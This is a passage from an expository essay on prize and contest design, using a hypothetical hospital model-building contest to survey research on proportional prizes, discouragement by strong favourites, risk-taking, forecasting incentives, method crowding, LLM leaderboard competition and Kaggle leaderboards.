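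Cason and colleagues then tested a different way of sharing, in which each contestant's share of the prize money equals its share of total output. Students at Purdue University had five minutes to add up as many sets of five two-digit numbers as they could. In each round they chose between a piece rate of 40 cents per correct answer and a four-person contest for 20 dollars. Their three rivals were people from earlier sessions, whose piece-rate scores they saw before choosing. In some rounds the best performer won the whole 20 dollars, and in others the group shared it in proportion to correct answers. Each of the 69 students made this choice three times under each prize rule.

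The proportional prize attracted 129 entries out of 207, compared with 85 for winner-take-all. Most of the difference came from people who faced strong rivals. When one rival was a "superstar", with one of the highest scores from the earlier sessions, 7 per cent entered the winner-take-all contest and 51 per cent the proportional one. Against a weaker group, more than 90 per cent entered under either prize. The strongest students were about equally likely to enter either contest, and the type of prize did not significantly affect entrants' performance. Entrants gave 1,509 correct answers in total with proportional prizes, 40 per cent more than the 1,077 with winner-take-all.

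The people who stayed out of the contest also worked, for the piece rate. Including their answers, the totals were 2,580 and 2,517, so the proportional prize mostly moved work from the piece rate into the contest. That suits a foundation that wants newcomers in its field, but it helps the hospital much less, because the strongest students entered both kinds of contest.

*Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) reports an experiment in which 144 students were paired at random in each round and could not opt out. Each student chose an effort between 0 and 100, at a cost that rose with its square. A computer multiplied each effort by a random number, which varied less in some contests than in others, to determine performance. It then awarded 100 tokens in one of three ways: to the higher performer, by a raffle weighted by performance, or in proportion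 to performance.

| Rule | Predicted effort | Observed effort |
|---|---|---|
| Higher performer takes all | 70.7 | 62.4 |
| Raffle | 34.6 | 51.3 |
| Proportional shares | 34.6 | 45.2 |

The ranking was the same when the numbers varied more. The theory predicts equal effort under the raffle and the proportional rule, but students put in more under the raffle. Some of the excess effort probably came from the pleasure of winning. Nearly 60 per cent of the students spent money in a further contest that had no prize, and those who spent most there also worked hardest in the others. Risk-averse students put in less effort under all three rules, although the link was weakest under the proportional rule.

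The two experiments point in different directions because they put people in different conditions. In the first, people differed in ability and could do something else instead of competing, and proportional prizes helped. In the second, equally placed people had to take part, and winner-take-all drew more effort. The adding task was also a poor test of effort, since five minutes left little room to respond to pay. In the sessions without a choice, students averaged 13.4 correct answers under winner-take-all and 13.6 under proportional prizes.

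### Matching the schedule to the contest

The table lists the conditions behind each result. The last two rows report experiments, which compared only the rules the researchers tested.

| Source | Ability and costs | Luck | Can contestants choose their risk? | Sponsor's aim | Best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovanu and Sela | Private ability; linear or concave costs | None | No | Total effort | One prize |
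| Zhang | Private ability; convex costs | None | No | Total effort | One prize in some small fields; several, in descending order, in large ones |
| Drugov and Ryvkin | Equal ability; convex costs | Bell curve or similar | No | Total effort | One prize |
| Drugov and Ryvkin | Equal ability; convex costs | Power law | No | Total effort | Equal prizes for all but the last |
| Ozdenoren and Erkurt | Equal ability; fixed cost per draw, no limit on draws | Random quality of each draw | Only by deciding when to stop | Research effort or quality of entries | Any division that pays the last nothing |
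| Kim and colleagues | Equal ability; convex, concave or mixed costs | Chosen by contestants | Yes | Average output, and often the best entry | One prize |
| Golrezaei and colleagues | Equal ability; convex costs | None | No | Average quality of all entries | Equal prizes for all but the last |
| Golrezaei and colleagues | Equal ability; convex or concave costs | None | No | Mix of average quality and quality shown to readers | First prize at least as large as the rest, equal middle prizes, nothing for the last |
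| Cason and colleagues (2010) | Unequal ability; free to stay out | Little | No | Entry and total output in the contest | Proportional shares |
| Cason and colleagues (2020) | Equal costs; must take part | Random multiplier | No | Effort | Whole prize to the best performer |

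## Strong favourites and the discouragement of weaker entrants

In many research contests everybody knows who the favourite is. One of the hospital's two teams might belong to a technology company that owns its computers, while the other is a university group that has to rent them. The discouragement effect is the fall in effort or entry among contestants who face a much stronger rival. In the basic models the favourite also works less, so the sponsor gets less effort from both sides.

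### Two teams with unequal costs

Suppose a unit of work costs the company 1,000 dollars and the university group 2,000, and the two compete in Tullock's raffle. Write x₁ and c₁ for the company's work and its cost per unit, x₂ and c₂ for the group's, and V for the prize. Each team keeps working until its last unit brings in exactly as much expected prize as it costs:

V·x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₁ and V·x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₂

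Dividing one equation by the other gives x₂/x₁ = c₁/c₂, so the team with half the cost does twice the work. Substituting that back gives

x₁ = V·c₂/(c₁ + c₂)² and x₂ = V·c₁/(c₁ + c₂)²

If the prize is $100,000 and a unit of work costs the company $1,000 and the group $2,000, the company does 22.2 units and the group 11.1. Each spends about $22,200, but the company wins two times in three. Two companies with the lower cost would do 25 units each if they competed against each other.

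Most of the group's shortfall comes from its higher cost. Two university groups competing with each other would do only 12.5 units each, so discouragement accounts only for the further 11 per cent drop to 11.1. The company's effort also falls by 11 per cent, from 25 units to 22.2, because extra work changes the odds less when a contest is lopsided. If the company stayed at 25 units against the group's 11.1, it would win 69.2 per cent of the time. Cutting back to 22.2 saves it 2,800 dollars and lowers its expected prize by about 2,600 dollars.

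The losses grow quickly as the gap widens:

| Group's cost per unit (company's is $1,000) | Company's work | Group's work | Company's chance of winning | Each team's work, compared with facing an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 100% |
| $2,000 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 67% | 89% |
| $5,000 | 13.9 | 2.8 | 83% | 56% |
| $10,000 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 91% | 33% |

A weak team may also stay out. If two companies are already competing, they do 50 units of work in total, and a newcomer's first bit of work raises its expected winnings by 2,000 dollars per unit. Each unit costs the university group 2,000 dollars, so the group has no reason to enter.

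An uneven field reduces total effort more when effort alone decides the winner. In the all-pay auction, the group would lose money by doing more than 50 units even if it were sure to win, so the company never needs to do more than that. The company does 25 units on average and the group 12.5, and the group does nothing half of the time. Their average total is 37.5 units, compared with 100 for two companies.

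### Golf with and without Tiger Woods

Jennifer Brown (2011), in *Quitters Never Win*, looked for the discouragement effect in professional golf, where effort, including practice rounds and studying the course, shows up fairly directly in the score. For several years Tiger Woods was far better than anyone else on the American men's tour, but he skipped many tournaments. According to Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009), which describes the working paper, Brown used results from 1999 to 2006. She compared each player's scores on the same course with and without Woods competing, and controlled for the weather and the strength of the field.

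On average, players needed about 0.2 more strokes in the first round when Woods played, and 0.8 more over the whole tournament. The effect varied with how well Woods was playing, and Brown found no sign that media attention or riskier play explained it. In the working paper, the better players did worse by nearly one stroke, while those with no realistic chance of winning were unaffected. A University of Chicago release, *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011), gives Brown's estimate that Woods would have earned 48.4 million dollars instead of 54.5 million if his rivals had played as well as usual.

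Connolly and Rendleman disputed the result in a 2014 comment, arguing that Brown had left out tournaments that met her own criteria. They also objected that her measure of uncertainty allowed for a player having a good or bad season, but not for conditions shared by everybody in a tournament, such as wet grass or awkward hole positions. If a hundred golfers all score badly because the course is wet, their scores should be treated much more like one observation than a hundred.

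Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, repeated the analysis with both changes. The table gives their estimates for players ranked in the world's top 20. Economists usually treat an estimate as different from zero only if it is at least about twice its standard error.

| Result and sample | Extra strokes with Woods | Standard error, Brown's method | Standard error, also allowing for shared conditions |
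|---|---|---|---|
| First round, close to Brown's sample | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| First round, more tournaments | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Whole tournament, close to Brown's sample | 1.17 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Whole tournament, more tournaments | 1.09 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

The first-round effect among top players is still statistically significant, but only barely. The whole-tournament effect is not, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a loss of two or three strokes. Unlike Brown, Babington and colleagues had no television audience figures. Connolly and Rendleman did have them and reproduced Brown's whole-tournament result, but it lost significance once they made both changes.

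Babington and colleagues did not find the effect in other sports either. In women's golf, Annika Sörenstam won 72 tournaments in the period they studied, against 31 for her closest rival, but top players did no worse when she played, within the margin of error. The same was true of highly ranked skiers who faced Hermann Maier or Lindsey Vonn, although the winner in skiing gets about a third of the prize money, compared with 18 per cent in men's golf.

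Discouragement may still be hard to find in golf, because so many players win prize money. Babington and colleagues describe a model by Szymanski and Valletti in which two weak contestants face an almost unbeatable one. If there is a second prize, the weak contestants compete for it as if the favourite were not there. If the hospital offered 37,000 dollars for second place, two university groups would each spend about 9,250 dollars even though neither had a realistic chance of coming first.

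Head-to-head sports give clearer evidence. Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, studied 4,776 professional darts matches, using the random element in the draw. The weaker player threw worse as the gap in ability grew, even at moderate gaps. The favourite threw slightly better rather than easing off. Brox and Goller suggest that favourites may choke in close matches or dread losing to a much weaker opponent. A darts player also saves very little by throwing carelessly, whereas a company saves wages and computing by doing less research, so favourites in research contests may still ease off as the theory predicts.

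In *The Queen's Gambit*, Bilen and Matros (2023) found that chess players always performed worse when playing directly against a superstar. According to an earlier version of the paper, the mere presence of a superstar in the field helped the other players when the skill gap was small and hurt them when it was large.

### Programmers of different skill

Research contests rarely pit one team against another in a knockout, and a sponsor who opens the field adds rivals of every level. Moldovanu and Sela's model, in which each team knows only its own ability, implies that teams respond differently according to how able they are. In the earlier three-team example with a single prize, adding a fourth team changes each team's work as follows:

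| Team's cost per unit | Work with three teams | Work with four teams |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 154,500 units | 163,500 units |
| 75 cents | 30,100 units | 15,400 units |
| 90 cents | 4,300 units | 900 units |

When another team enters the contest, a weak team changes little because it was already doing little. A middling team's chances fall sharply because it has to beat one more rival of roughly its own strength. The ablest team expects a large profit and gives up some of it to stay ahead, since the field is now more likely to include a team nearly as good.

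Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, tested this on TopCoder's programming contests. They used 755 contests with cash prizes from 2005 to 2007, entered by 2,775 programmers from the upper of the site's two divisions. Programmers were assigned to rooms at random, so Boudreau and colleagues could compare the scores of similarly rated people in rooms of 17 and 19.

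As in the model, the least skilled did about as well in either room, those in the middle did worse in the larger one, and the most skilled did better there. Only about 5 per cent of the observations, or roughly one person per room, lay in the range where extra rivals helped.

That one person may be who matters to a hospital that wants only the best model. Boudreau and colleagues fitted the model to the data and simulated an increase in room size from 14 to 25. The average score fell by 41 points and the highest rose by 386. This result is more optimistic than the comparison of rooms by Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, in which the best score rose only on problems that combined several kinds of knowledge. The simulation also includes rooms larger than any in the data. The study examines the effect of adding rivals, most of them ordinary, so it cannot show how programmers respond to one overwhelming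 favourite.

### What the remedies cost the sponsor

Excluding the favourite is the bluntest remedy. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries showed in 1993 that it can increase total effort in an all-pay auction. If the company, with a cost of 1,000 dollars per unit, faces two university groups with costs of 2,000 and 2,200, the weaker group stays out and the other two teams together do 37.5 units on average. Without the company, the two groups are closely matched and together do about 43.4. That helps a foundation that wants as much work as possible. The hospital gains almost nothing, because the average effort behind the best entry only rises from 29.2 to 29.6 units, and it loses any knowledge that only the company has.

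Excluding the favourite reduces total work if luck plays a larger part. In the raffle, the same three teams do 38.5 units in total, while the two groups alone do only 23.8. Even in the all-pay auction, excluding the favourite brings no gain if the weaker group's cost is 2,500 dollars per unit, because the two groups are then too unequal.

A sponsor can instead keep the favourite and adjust the scoring. A handicap lowers a contestant's score by a fixed percentage, and a head start adds a bonus to a weaker contestant's score. If the hospital's raffle counts only half of the company's work, the company and the group have equal chances. The company's work rises from 22.2 to 25 units, and the group's rises from 11.1 to 12.5. But the hospital now pays the prize to the group half the time, although the group does half as much work as the company. The hospital also has to know the cost gap to set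 the right handicap. If it counts only a quarter of the company's work, effort falls back to 22.2 and 11.1 units, and the group wins two times in three.

In a field study of darts, where throwing first is an advantage, Brox and Goller found that this head start improved the weaker player's performance without hurting the favourite's, especially when the gap between the players was large. They also cite a laboratory auction by Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech in which favouring the weaker bidder encouraged that bidder, but the stronger one bid less aggressively, which cancelled the benefit. With three contestants, handicapping the strongest can harm the weakest, as Kirkegaard showed in 2013, according to *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021).

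Sponsors who feel they must treat everyone alike may not need handicaps if the contest has several parts. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) studies two contestants who compete on several tasks at once, when luck plays a large enough part in each. If the prize can depend only on how many tasks each contestant wins, the rule that brings out the most effort splits the prize unless someone wins by a sufficient margin. This rule can bring out as much effort as openly favouring the weaker contestant, but the percentage of effort lost stays the same or grows as the contestants' costs move further apart.

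Skill divisions let people compete with others of similar ability. When Boudreau and colleagues simulated splitting TopCoder's upper division into four, the best programmers in the top group gained about 1,500 points and the best in the bottom group gained 268. People just above each new boundary did worse because they no longer had weaker rivals close behind them. The three problems are usually worth 1,750 points in total, and the highest score in the data was 1,722, so the 1,500-point gain is best treated as evidence that scores would rise, without relying on its exact size.

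TopCoder already pays prizes in every room, so sorting competitors into rooms by skill need not cost it more. The hospital has only one prize, which separate divisions would have to share. If two companies and two university groups compete in one raffle for the whole prize, the companies do 25 units of work each and the groups do none. If the companies and the groups compete in separate divisions, with a 50,000-dollar prize in each, the groups do 6.25 units each, but the companies do only 12.5 each, and total work falls from 50 units to 37.5.

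A sponsor can also reserve only part of the money for weaker entrants, as conferences do with a best student paper award. Suppose one company and two university groups enter the raffle. With a single open prize, the company does 24 units of work and the groups do 8 each. If the hospital reserves 30,000 dollars for the groups, who can still win the other 70,000, each group does 10.8 units and the company does 17.3. The total barely changes, but more than half of it now comes from the groups. This suits a foundation that wants to train newcomers, but it is a poor choice for the hospital.

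Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2022), in *Contests to Incentivize a Target Group*, asked how a sponsor should award prizes if it cares only about one group's work. If every prize is reserved for one group or another, the sponsor should give the target group's whole budget to that group's best performer. But equal prizes for several top places, open to everyone, can work better, depending on how common the target group is and on the abilities in both groups.

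### Unequal computing power

In AI contests, the cost gap often comes from differences in computing power, and one team's costs can be far more than twice another's. An open ranking doesn't change any team's costs, and seeing the leader's score may discourage a weak team further.

A cap on computing power works as a handicap because it binds only the teams that would have used more. Suppose that all work is computing and the hospital limits each team to 15 units in the raffle. The company's work falls from 22.2 units to 15, while the group's rises from 11.1 to 12.4 because it now has a better chance of winning. Total work falls from 33.3 to 27.4 units. In the all-pay auction, a cap of 24 units leads both teams to do the full 24. Total work rises from 37.5 to 48 units, but the average effort behind the best entry falls from 29.2 to 24.

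Whether that loss matters to the hospital depends on where it will use the model. If the model has to run on the hospital's own modest machines, a cap on the computing used for predictions rules out only entries it could not have used. If the hospital could rent as much computing as it liked, the same cap might exclude the best entry. Such a cap also does little to limit experiments before the deadline. A company can still try hundreds of variants on its own computers and submit the best one that fits, while the university group can try only a few.

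## Which approach to try: risk-taking and crowding on the same method

A university group that can run only a few experiments still has to choose which ones. Its choice of method determines how much its results will vary and how similar its approach is to its rivals'. A prize for the best entry affects both, possibly in ways the sponsor doesn't want.

### Why rank rewards risk

Suppose the company's model is almost certain to reach 85 per cent accuracy. The university group has a standard method that averages 82 per cent, with a standard deviation of one point, and an experimental one that averages 80 per cent, with a standard deviation of five points. If the hospital paid for each point of accuracy, the group would use the standard method. In a contest, the group wins only if it beats 85 per cent. If results are normally distributed, the standard method does that about one time in 740 and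 the experimental one about one time in six, so the group chooses the experimental method.

The company wants the opposite. If it switched to a method with the same average but a standard deviation of five points, the group's chance of winning would rise from 16 to 24 per cent.

The hospital benefits from the group's gamble because it will use only the better of the two models. That model averages about 85.4 per cent accuracy if the group gambles and 85.0 if it plays safe. Risk-taking hurts a sponsor that is affected by every contestant's result, such as an investor whose fund managers compete for a bonus.

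Evenly matched teams have a different reason to gamble. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) lets the contestants in a Lazear–Rosen tournament choose how much luck affects their output. Two equal teams each win half the time however much luck matters, so neither loses by increasing it. Both gain, because an extra point of accuracy adds less to a team's chance of winning when luck matters more, so they can stop working sooner and still have an even chance of the prize. In the model's only equilibrium, they take excessive risks and do little work.

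Overconfidence can weaken this effect. According to *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025), a contestant who wrongly believes he is the favourite may take less risk, because a larger role for luck would threaten his imagined lead.

Hvide's remedy is to give the highest prize to the "most moderate" output. That might work for traders at a bank, but the hospital would be passing over its best model. The problem is also smaller in the model by Kim and colleagues, where output can't fall below zero, so a team has to do some work before it has any output to put at risk.

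### Carrying on with a losing project

*Gambling in Contests* (Seel and Strack, 2012) leaves effort out of the model. Each contestant has a project whose value changes at random, sees only their own project, and decides when to stop. A contestant whose project hits zero must stop, and the highest final value wins. If projects lose value on average, someone paid according to final value would stop immediately.

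In a contest, it can't be an equilibrium for every contestant to stop at once. In the simplest case, gains and losses are equally likely and every project starts at 100. If all the others stopped immediately, the last contestant could carry on until its project reached either 101 or zero, and it would reach 101 and win about 99 per cent of the time. Every contestant therefore gambles in equilibrium. With two contestants, a project's final value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200. With ten, final values can be as high as 1,000, but 46 per cent of projects end up worth less than 1.

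A contestant who starts behind takes more risk. If one project starts at 100 and the other at 50, the second contestant gambles until its project either reaches 100 or is ruined at zero, each with probability one half. If it reaches 100, the contestant then gambles in the same way as the leader, who takes risks because it cannot see how its rival is doing. Seel and Strack contrast this with a 2007 model by Anderson and Cabral in which two rivals can see each other's progress. Both take risks until one is far enough ahead, and then the leader switches to the safe option.

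The sponsor of such a contest loses most when the projects are moderately bad. The sponsor loses little if the projects are nearly fair gambles, even when contestants gamble for a long time, and contestants stop almost at once if the projects are terrible.

Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024), in *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, tested this on 240 students at Maastricht University. Each student watched a number that started at 15 and went up or down by one, four times a second, for 90 seconds. They could stop it at any time, and in each pair the student with the higher final number won 1.50 euros. In other rounds the students had no rival, and their chance of winning was the final number divided by 30. The best choice in those rounds was to stop immediately. The table gives averages for the last five rounds of each kind.

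| Chance of going up at each step | Predicted final number, contest | Actual, contest | Actual, no rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.6% | 14.54 | 14.69 | 14.24 |
| 47.0% | 13.71 | 12.86 | 12.73 |
| 33.8% | 14.53 | 14.70 | 14.36 |

The contest results follow the predicted pattern, with the largest losses in the middle row. But the students lost about as much with no rival to beat, so they did much of their gambling for other reasons. With the worst odds, they did slightly better in the contest than without a rival, and Embrey and colleagues suggest that competing may take away some of the pleasure of gambling. People who keep gambling for fun with 1.50 euros at stake are weak evidence of how a team would behave with three months of work at risk.

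There is more support for the idea that trailing contestants gamble. Embrey and colleagues cite an experiment by Nieken and Sliwka in which contestants who started behind tended to choose the riskier of two options. In another experiment, by Dijk and co-authors, students who were behind in an investment contest bought assets with a small chance of a large gain, while the leaders did the reverse.

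Daniel Gross's 2020 article *Creativity Under Fire* looks for a similar pattern in commercial logo-design contests. It measures originality by how much a new design differs from earlier ones. As competition grew, designers became more likely to try an original idea instead of adjusting an old one, but under very heavy competition they stopped submitting. The increase in originality fits the theory, since a designer with no serious rival is in the position of a leader and has little reason to risk a new idea. The drop in submissions is another example of the discouragement effect.

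### Exaggerated forecasts

In a forecasting contest, a team can gamble without changing its method, by reporting something other than what it believes. Suppose ten forecasters all think an event has a 60 per cent chance. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the prize goes to the forecast with the smallest squared error, the square of the gap between forecast and outcome. An honest report of 60 per cent has an expected squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for a report of 100 per cent. But if all ten are honest, they tie and each has a 10 per cent chance of the prize. If one reports 100 per cent while the others report 60, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, and so has a 60 per cent chance.

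Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, blame the noise in the outcomes. When an event with a 5 per cent chance happens, a careful forecaster who said 6 per cent scores worse than a careless one who said 30 per cent. They prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium for a wide range of beliefs if the organiser can score forecasts against the true probabilities.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Srinivasan and colleagues' mechanism, "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd", estimates them from the other contestants' forecasts. To score one forecaster on one question, it ranks the other forecasters by their errors on the remaining questions, then averages the forecasts that roughly the top 5 per cent made on the question being scored. The forecaster's error is the squared distance from that average, so the question's outcome no longer counts directly. The mechanism adds no randomness,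 unlike earlier proposals, which encouraged honest forecasts by choosing the winner partly by chance. Srinivasan and colleagues know of no important competition that has adopted one of those proposals.

They tested their scoring method on two sets of old forecasts: 1,683 people answering 50 yes-or-no questions in the 2023 Astral Codex Ten contest, and 304 people answering 58 questions in an American government programme. They scored everyone on random samples of 5 to 40 questions, by the usual method and by theirs. On both sets, their scores better predicted people's errors on ten other questions.

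This is good evidence that the mechanism finds skilled forecasters with fewer questions. Old forecasts can't show whether it makes people more honest, and the proof of honesty covers only the ideal contest with known probabilities. The mechanism also puts anyone who knows something the others don't at a disadvantage. If the best of the other forecasters say 20 per cent and one has good reason to say 80, the program treats the 80 as a large error. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that forecasters will not end up guessing what the others will say, because the program picks the others for their accuracy. That answers the concern for a forecaster whose information is much like everybody else's, but not for the one who has good reason to say 80.

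The hospital has a mild version of the same problem if it asks for each patient's probability of returning, since a patient either returns or does not. With thousands of test patients, luck mostly averages out, so contestants gain little by exaggerating.

### Two methods, one prize

Contestants also have reasons to resemble one another when no scoring rule tells them to. Suppose there are two ways to solve the hospital's problem. Method A works with probability 0.5 and method B with probability 0.3, independently of each other. Two teams using the same method succeed or fail together, and joint winners split the 100,000 dollars. If nobody succeeds, the hospital keeps the money. A team's expected prize is then:

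| | Rival uses A | Rival uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Team uses A | $25,000 | $42,500 |
| Team uses B | $22,500 | $15,000 |

A team using B against a rival on A wins alone with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and shares the prize with the same probability. Its expected winnings are 15,000 + 7,500 = 22,500 dollars. A pays better whatever the rival does, so both teams choose A, and the hospital gets a solution with probability 0.5. With one team on each method, that probability would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65.

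If one team switched to B, the expected payout would rise by $15,000, with the rival gaining $17,500 and the switching team losing $2,500. In a 1987 article on research portfolios, Dasgupta and Maskin made the general point that competing researchers choose projects that are more alike than is good for society. If B costs the same to try as A, the hospital gains from having a team try it whenever B has any chance of working, but a team will choose B only if that chance is greater than one in three.

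The problem depends on the assumption that two attempts with A succeed or fail together, which economists call perfect correlation. If the attempts were independent, at least one of two teams on A would succeed with probability 0.75, and the hospital would not want anybody on B. Putting both teams on A is as good as putting one on each method when the correlation between the two attempts with A is 0.4.

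Adding a third team can solve the problem. With all three on A, each expects 16,700 dollars, and a team that moves to B expects 20,000, so one of them moves. The other two now expect 22,500 each and stay on A. The hospital's chance of success rises to 0.65, so it has a reason to admit a third team even if that doesn't increase anyone's effort.

Specialists help too. If one of two teams knows B well enough to succeed with it 40 per cent of the time, it expects 30,000 dollars from B and 25,000 from A, so it chooses B, and the hospital's chance of getting a solution becomes 70 per cent.

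A sponsor can also change what the prize rewards. If the hospital split only 80,000 dollars between joint winners who used the same method, two teams using A would expect 20,000 each, and one would move to B. This works only if the hospital can tell whether two methods are the same, and teams would have an incentive to describe theirs as different.

Letina and Schmutzler (2019), in *Inducing Variety*, found a rule that does not require the sponsor to classify methods. In their model, the quality of an innovation depends on the approach, and nobody knows beforehand which approach is best. The best contest for the buyer is a "bonus tournament", in which a supplier can ask only for a low price or a high one. Suppose the hospital allows prices of 60,000 and 100,000 dollars and values each point of accuracy at 10,000 dollars. A team less than four points ahead of a rival asking for 60,000 must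 ask for 60,000 too, or the hospital will buy the rival's model. A team further ahead can ask for 100,000 and still be the better deal. Teams with similar methods will seldom be four points apart, so the higher price gives each of them a reason to try something different.

For some parameter values, the bonus tournament produces exactly as much variety as a planner would want, so a contest need not lead to the crowding in the example. An ordinary fixed prize pays the same for a narrow win as for a large one, so it gives contestants less reason to try a different approach.

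### Language models on a shared ranking

Companies that build language models compete on public rankings, so one might expect them to crowd on the same methods. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model this competition as a contest in which each developer divides its investment among categories of ability, such as maths and coding. A developer gains from beating rivals in each category, and the ranking gives each category a fixed weight.

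Developers that are equally good at turning investment into each ability can end up with the same profile of strengths and weaknesses. Differences between developers can sustain specialisation. In one example, each of two developers gets four times as much from investing in its own speciality as its rival would, and each invests only in that. Developers with different technologies can still build similar models. In another example, two developers need quite different inputs to improve the same ability, but one category carries 65 per cent of the weight, so each buys whatever input improves that category most, and their profiles are almost identical.

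To see what happens in practice, Raman and colleagues used ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations, collected between March 2024 and September 2026 by LM Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. For each developer's top model, they subtracted its overall strength and the average for each of eight categories, then compared the relative strengths and weaknesses that remained. Similarities between developers were close to what random shuffling would produce, though there were clusters. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and weak in coding and maths, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's formed another group. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, a relative strength or weakness lasted through every quarter.

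This comparison can find clusters, but it could hardly have found a profile common to all developers, because subtracting the category averages removes any strength they all share. The size of the remaining differences is more informative. It grew at first and then shrank, so developers have become less specialised, though some differences persist.

The ratings also show developers catching up where they are weak. Trailing the best rival by ten more points was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release, and measurement noise alone doesn't seem to explain this. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53 per cent, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth fell by 66 per cent.

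Customers have not settled on one supplier as the models became about equally capable. OpenRouter is a service that gives access to many companies' models. The effective number of developers used there, a count that gives less weight to those with small shares, rose 2.7 times between January 2025 and August 2026. OpenRouter carries only part of the world's traffic, and it chooses the model itself for some requests.

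Raman and colleagues don't claim that the rankings caused any of this. All the large developers faced them at once, so there is no comparison group, and models might have drawn closer anyway as techniques spread. The ratings also measure what models can do, while the hospital's problem in the two-method example was which methods the teams chose. Two companies whose models have different strengths may still train them in much the same way, and if that training fails on a problem, it will fail for both.

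## Feedback during the contest and public leaderboards

In most of the contests in earlier sections, teams don't learn how their rivals are doing until the end. Kaggle shows every team's best score while the contest is running. A team that sees a rival far ahead may give up, or it may realise that a result it thought good enough will not win and go back to work. The evidence on which reaction matters more is mixed.

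### One more attempt

In the hospital's contest, two teams have time for two draws each, and each draw costs 1,000 dollars. Without a ranking, a team stops after one draw if its result is in the top 10.3 per cent of possible results. Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, worked out what each team should do in the last round when the organiser publishes the first results.

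If the leading result is in the top share s of possible results and the leader stops, the trailing team overtakes it with probability s by drawing again. That draw is worth 100,000 × s dollars to the trailing team and costs 1,000 dollars, so the team continues unless the leading result is in the top 1 per cent. The leader gains from a second draw only if the trailing team beats the current best and the leader's new result is better still. The chance of that is s²/2, so the leader stops if its result is in the top 14.1 per cent.

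A team with a result in the top 5 per cent would therefore stop if it knew nothing about its rival, but would try again if it saw that its rival had a result in the top 2 per cent. A team with a poor result would normally try again, but would quit if it saw that its rival had a result in the top 0.5 per cent. A team with a result in the top 12 per cent would try again to be safe if it knew nothing about its rival, but can stop once it sees that it is ahead. On average the two teams make 3.72 draws with the ranking and 3.79 without it.

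The ranking works better without a deadline. Suppose the teams draw in turn for as long as they like. Each draw has one chance in a hundred of producing a result in the top 1 per cent, which the rival will not try to beat. That chance is worth 1,000 dollars, exactly the cost of the draw, so the trailing team is willing to continue until somebody has such a result. This takes 100 draws on average, the same as without a ranking. But the best entry is in the top 0.5 per cent on average, compared with the top 0.67 per cent without a ranking, because no team keeps searching after its rival has found a result in the top 1 per cent.

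Hudja and colleagues found the same pattern in their model. Public scores improve the expected winning entry when there are enough rounds, but make it worse in some shorter contests. A trailing team with little time left has few chances to catch up, so even a moderately good leading score can make it quit. The result also depends on the cost of an attempt and on how much results vary, so there is no general theoretical result on whether public scores help.

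### Evidence from Kaggle

Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied 57 Kaggle contests, which averaged 894 teams and a prize of $30,489. Kaggle computes public and final scores on separate data. The two had a correlation of 0.99, although teams can still fit their entries to the public data.

Teams reacted to the leaderboard. A submission was 2.8 percentage points more likely to be a team's last when the team's score was one standard deviation further behind the leader's. After a submission that raised the top score sharply, the total number of submissions fell by about 2 per cent, while the teams that went on to finish in the top ten submitted about 5 per cent more. The 5 per cent figure is partly a selection effect, since teams that submit more are more likely to finish in the top ten.

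All 57 contests had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall needed a model to estimate what would have happened without one. In the model, each team is either strong or weak, and its type determines how its scores vary. After every submission, a team sees the ranking and learns what its next submission would cost. It then starts that submission or quits for good. Lemus and Marshall estimated the costs from the teams' actual decisions to continue or quit. A submission cost 171 dollars on average, and in most contests the teams' total costs exceeded the prize.

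They then calculated how the same teams would behave if each could see only its own scores. By comparison, the leaderboard raised submissions by an average of 21 per cent and the best score by 1.7 per cent. The extra submissions came from strong teams, which tended to stop too early when they could not see their rivals. Weak teams seem to have submitted less with a leaderboard, but that estimate is imprecise. In about a fifth of the contests, the leaderboard lowered the best score.

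The leaderboard added the most submissions in contests where an attempt was expensive relative to the prize. Carrying on too long is costly in such contests, so teams with no information about their rivals stop early. The leaderboard also added more where strong teams' scores varied widely, perhaps because there were many ways to approach the problem. The lead then changes hands often, and a team that is behind has more reason to continue. Together these factors explain only 17 per cent of the differences between contests, so they are a rough guide for a sponsor.

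The estimates depend on several assumptions:

- Teams do not improve with practice. Lemus and Marshall found that the number of earlier submissions explained only another 2.3 per cent of the variation in scores.
- Teams do not hold back good entries to avoid provoking their rivals. In the data, big jumps in the top score came evenly throughout the contests.
- The leaderboard does not affect who enters. The Kaggle data cannot test this, because every contest had one.
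- Every team knows whether each rival is strong or weak, which real teams can only guess.

Lemus and Marshall also ran a randomised trial with 220 students at the University of Illinois, in 44 contests of five students each, half of which had a leaderboard. The students had ten days to predict the revenue of ten restaurants from their distance to a highway, using data on thirty others, and the prize was a 50-dollar gift card. Contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, compared with about 8 in those without one. The best score was also higher with a leaderboard, by about 30 per cent of the average best score.

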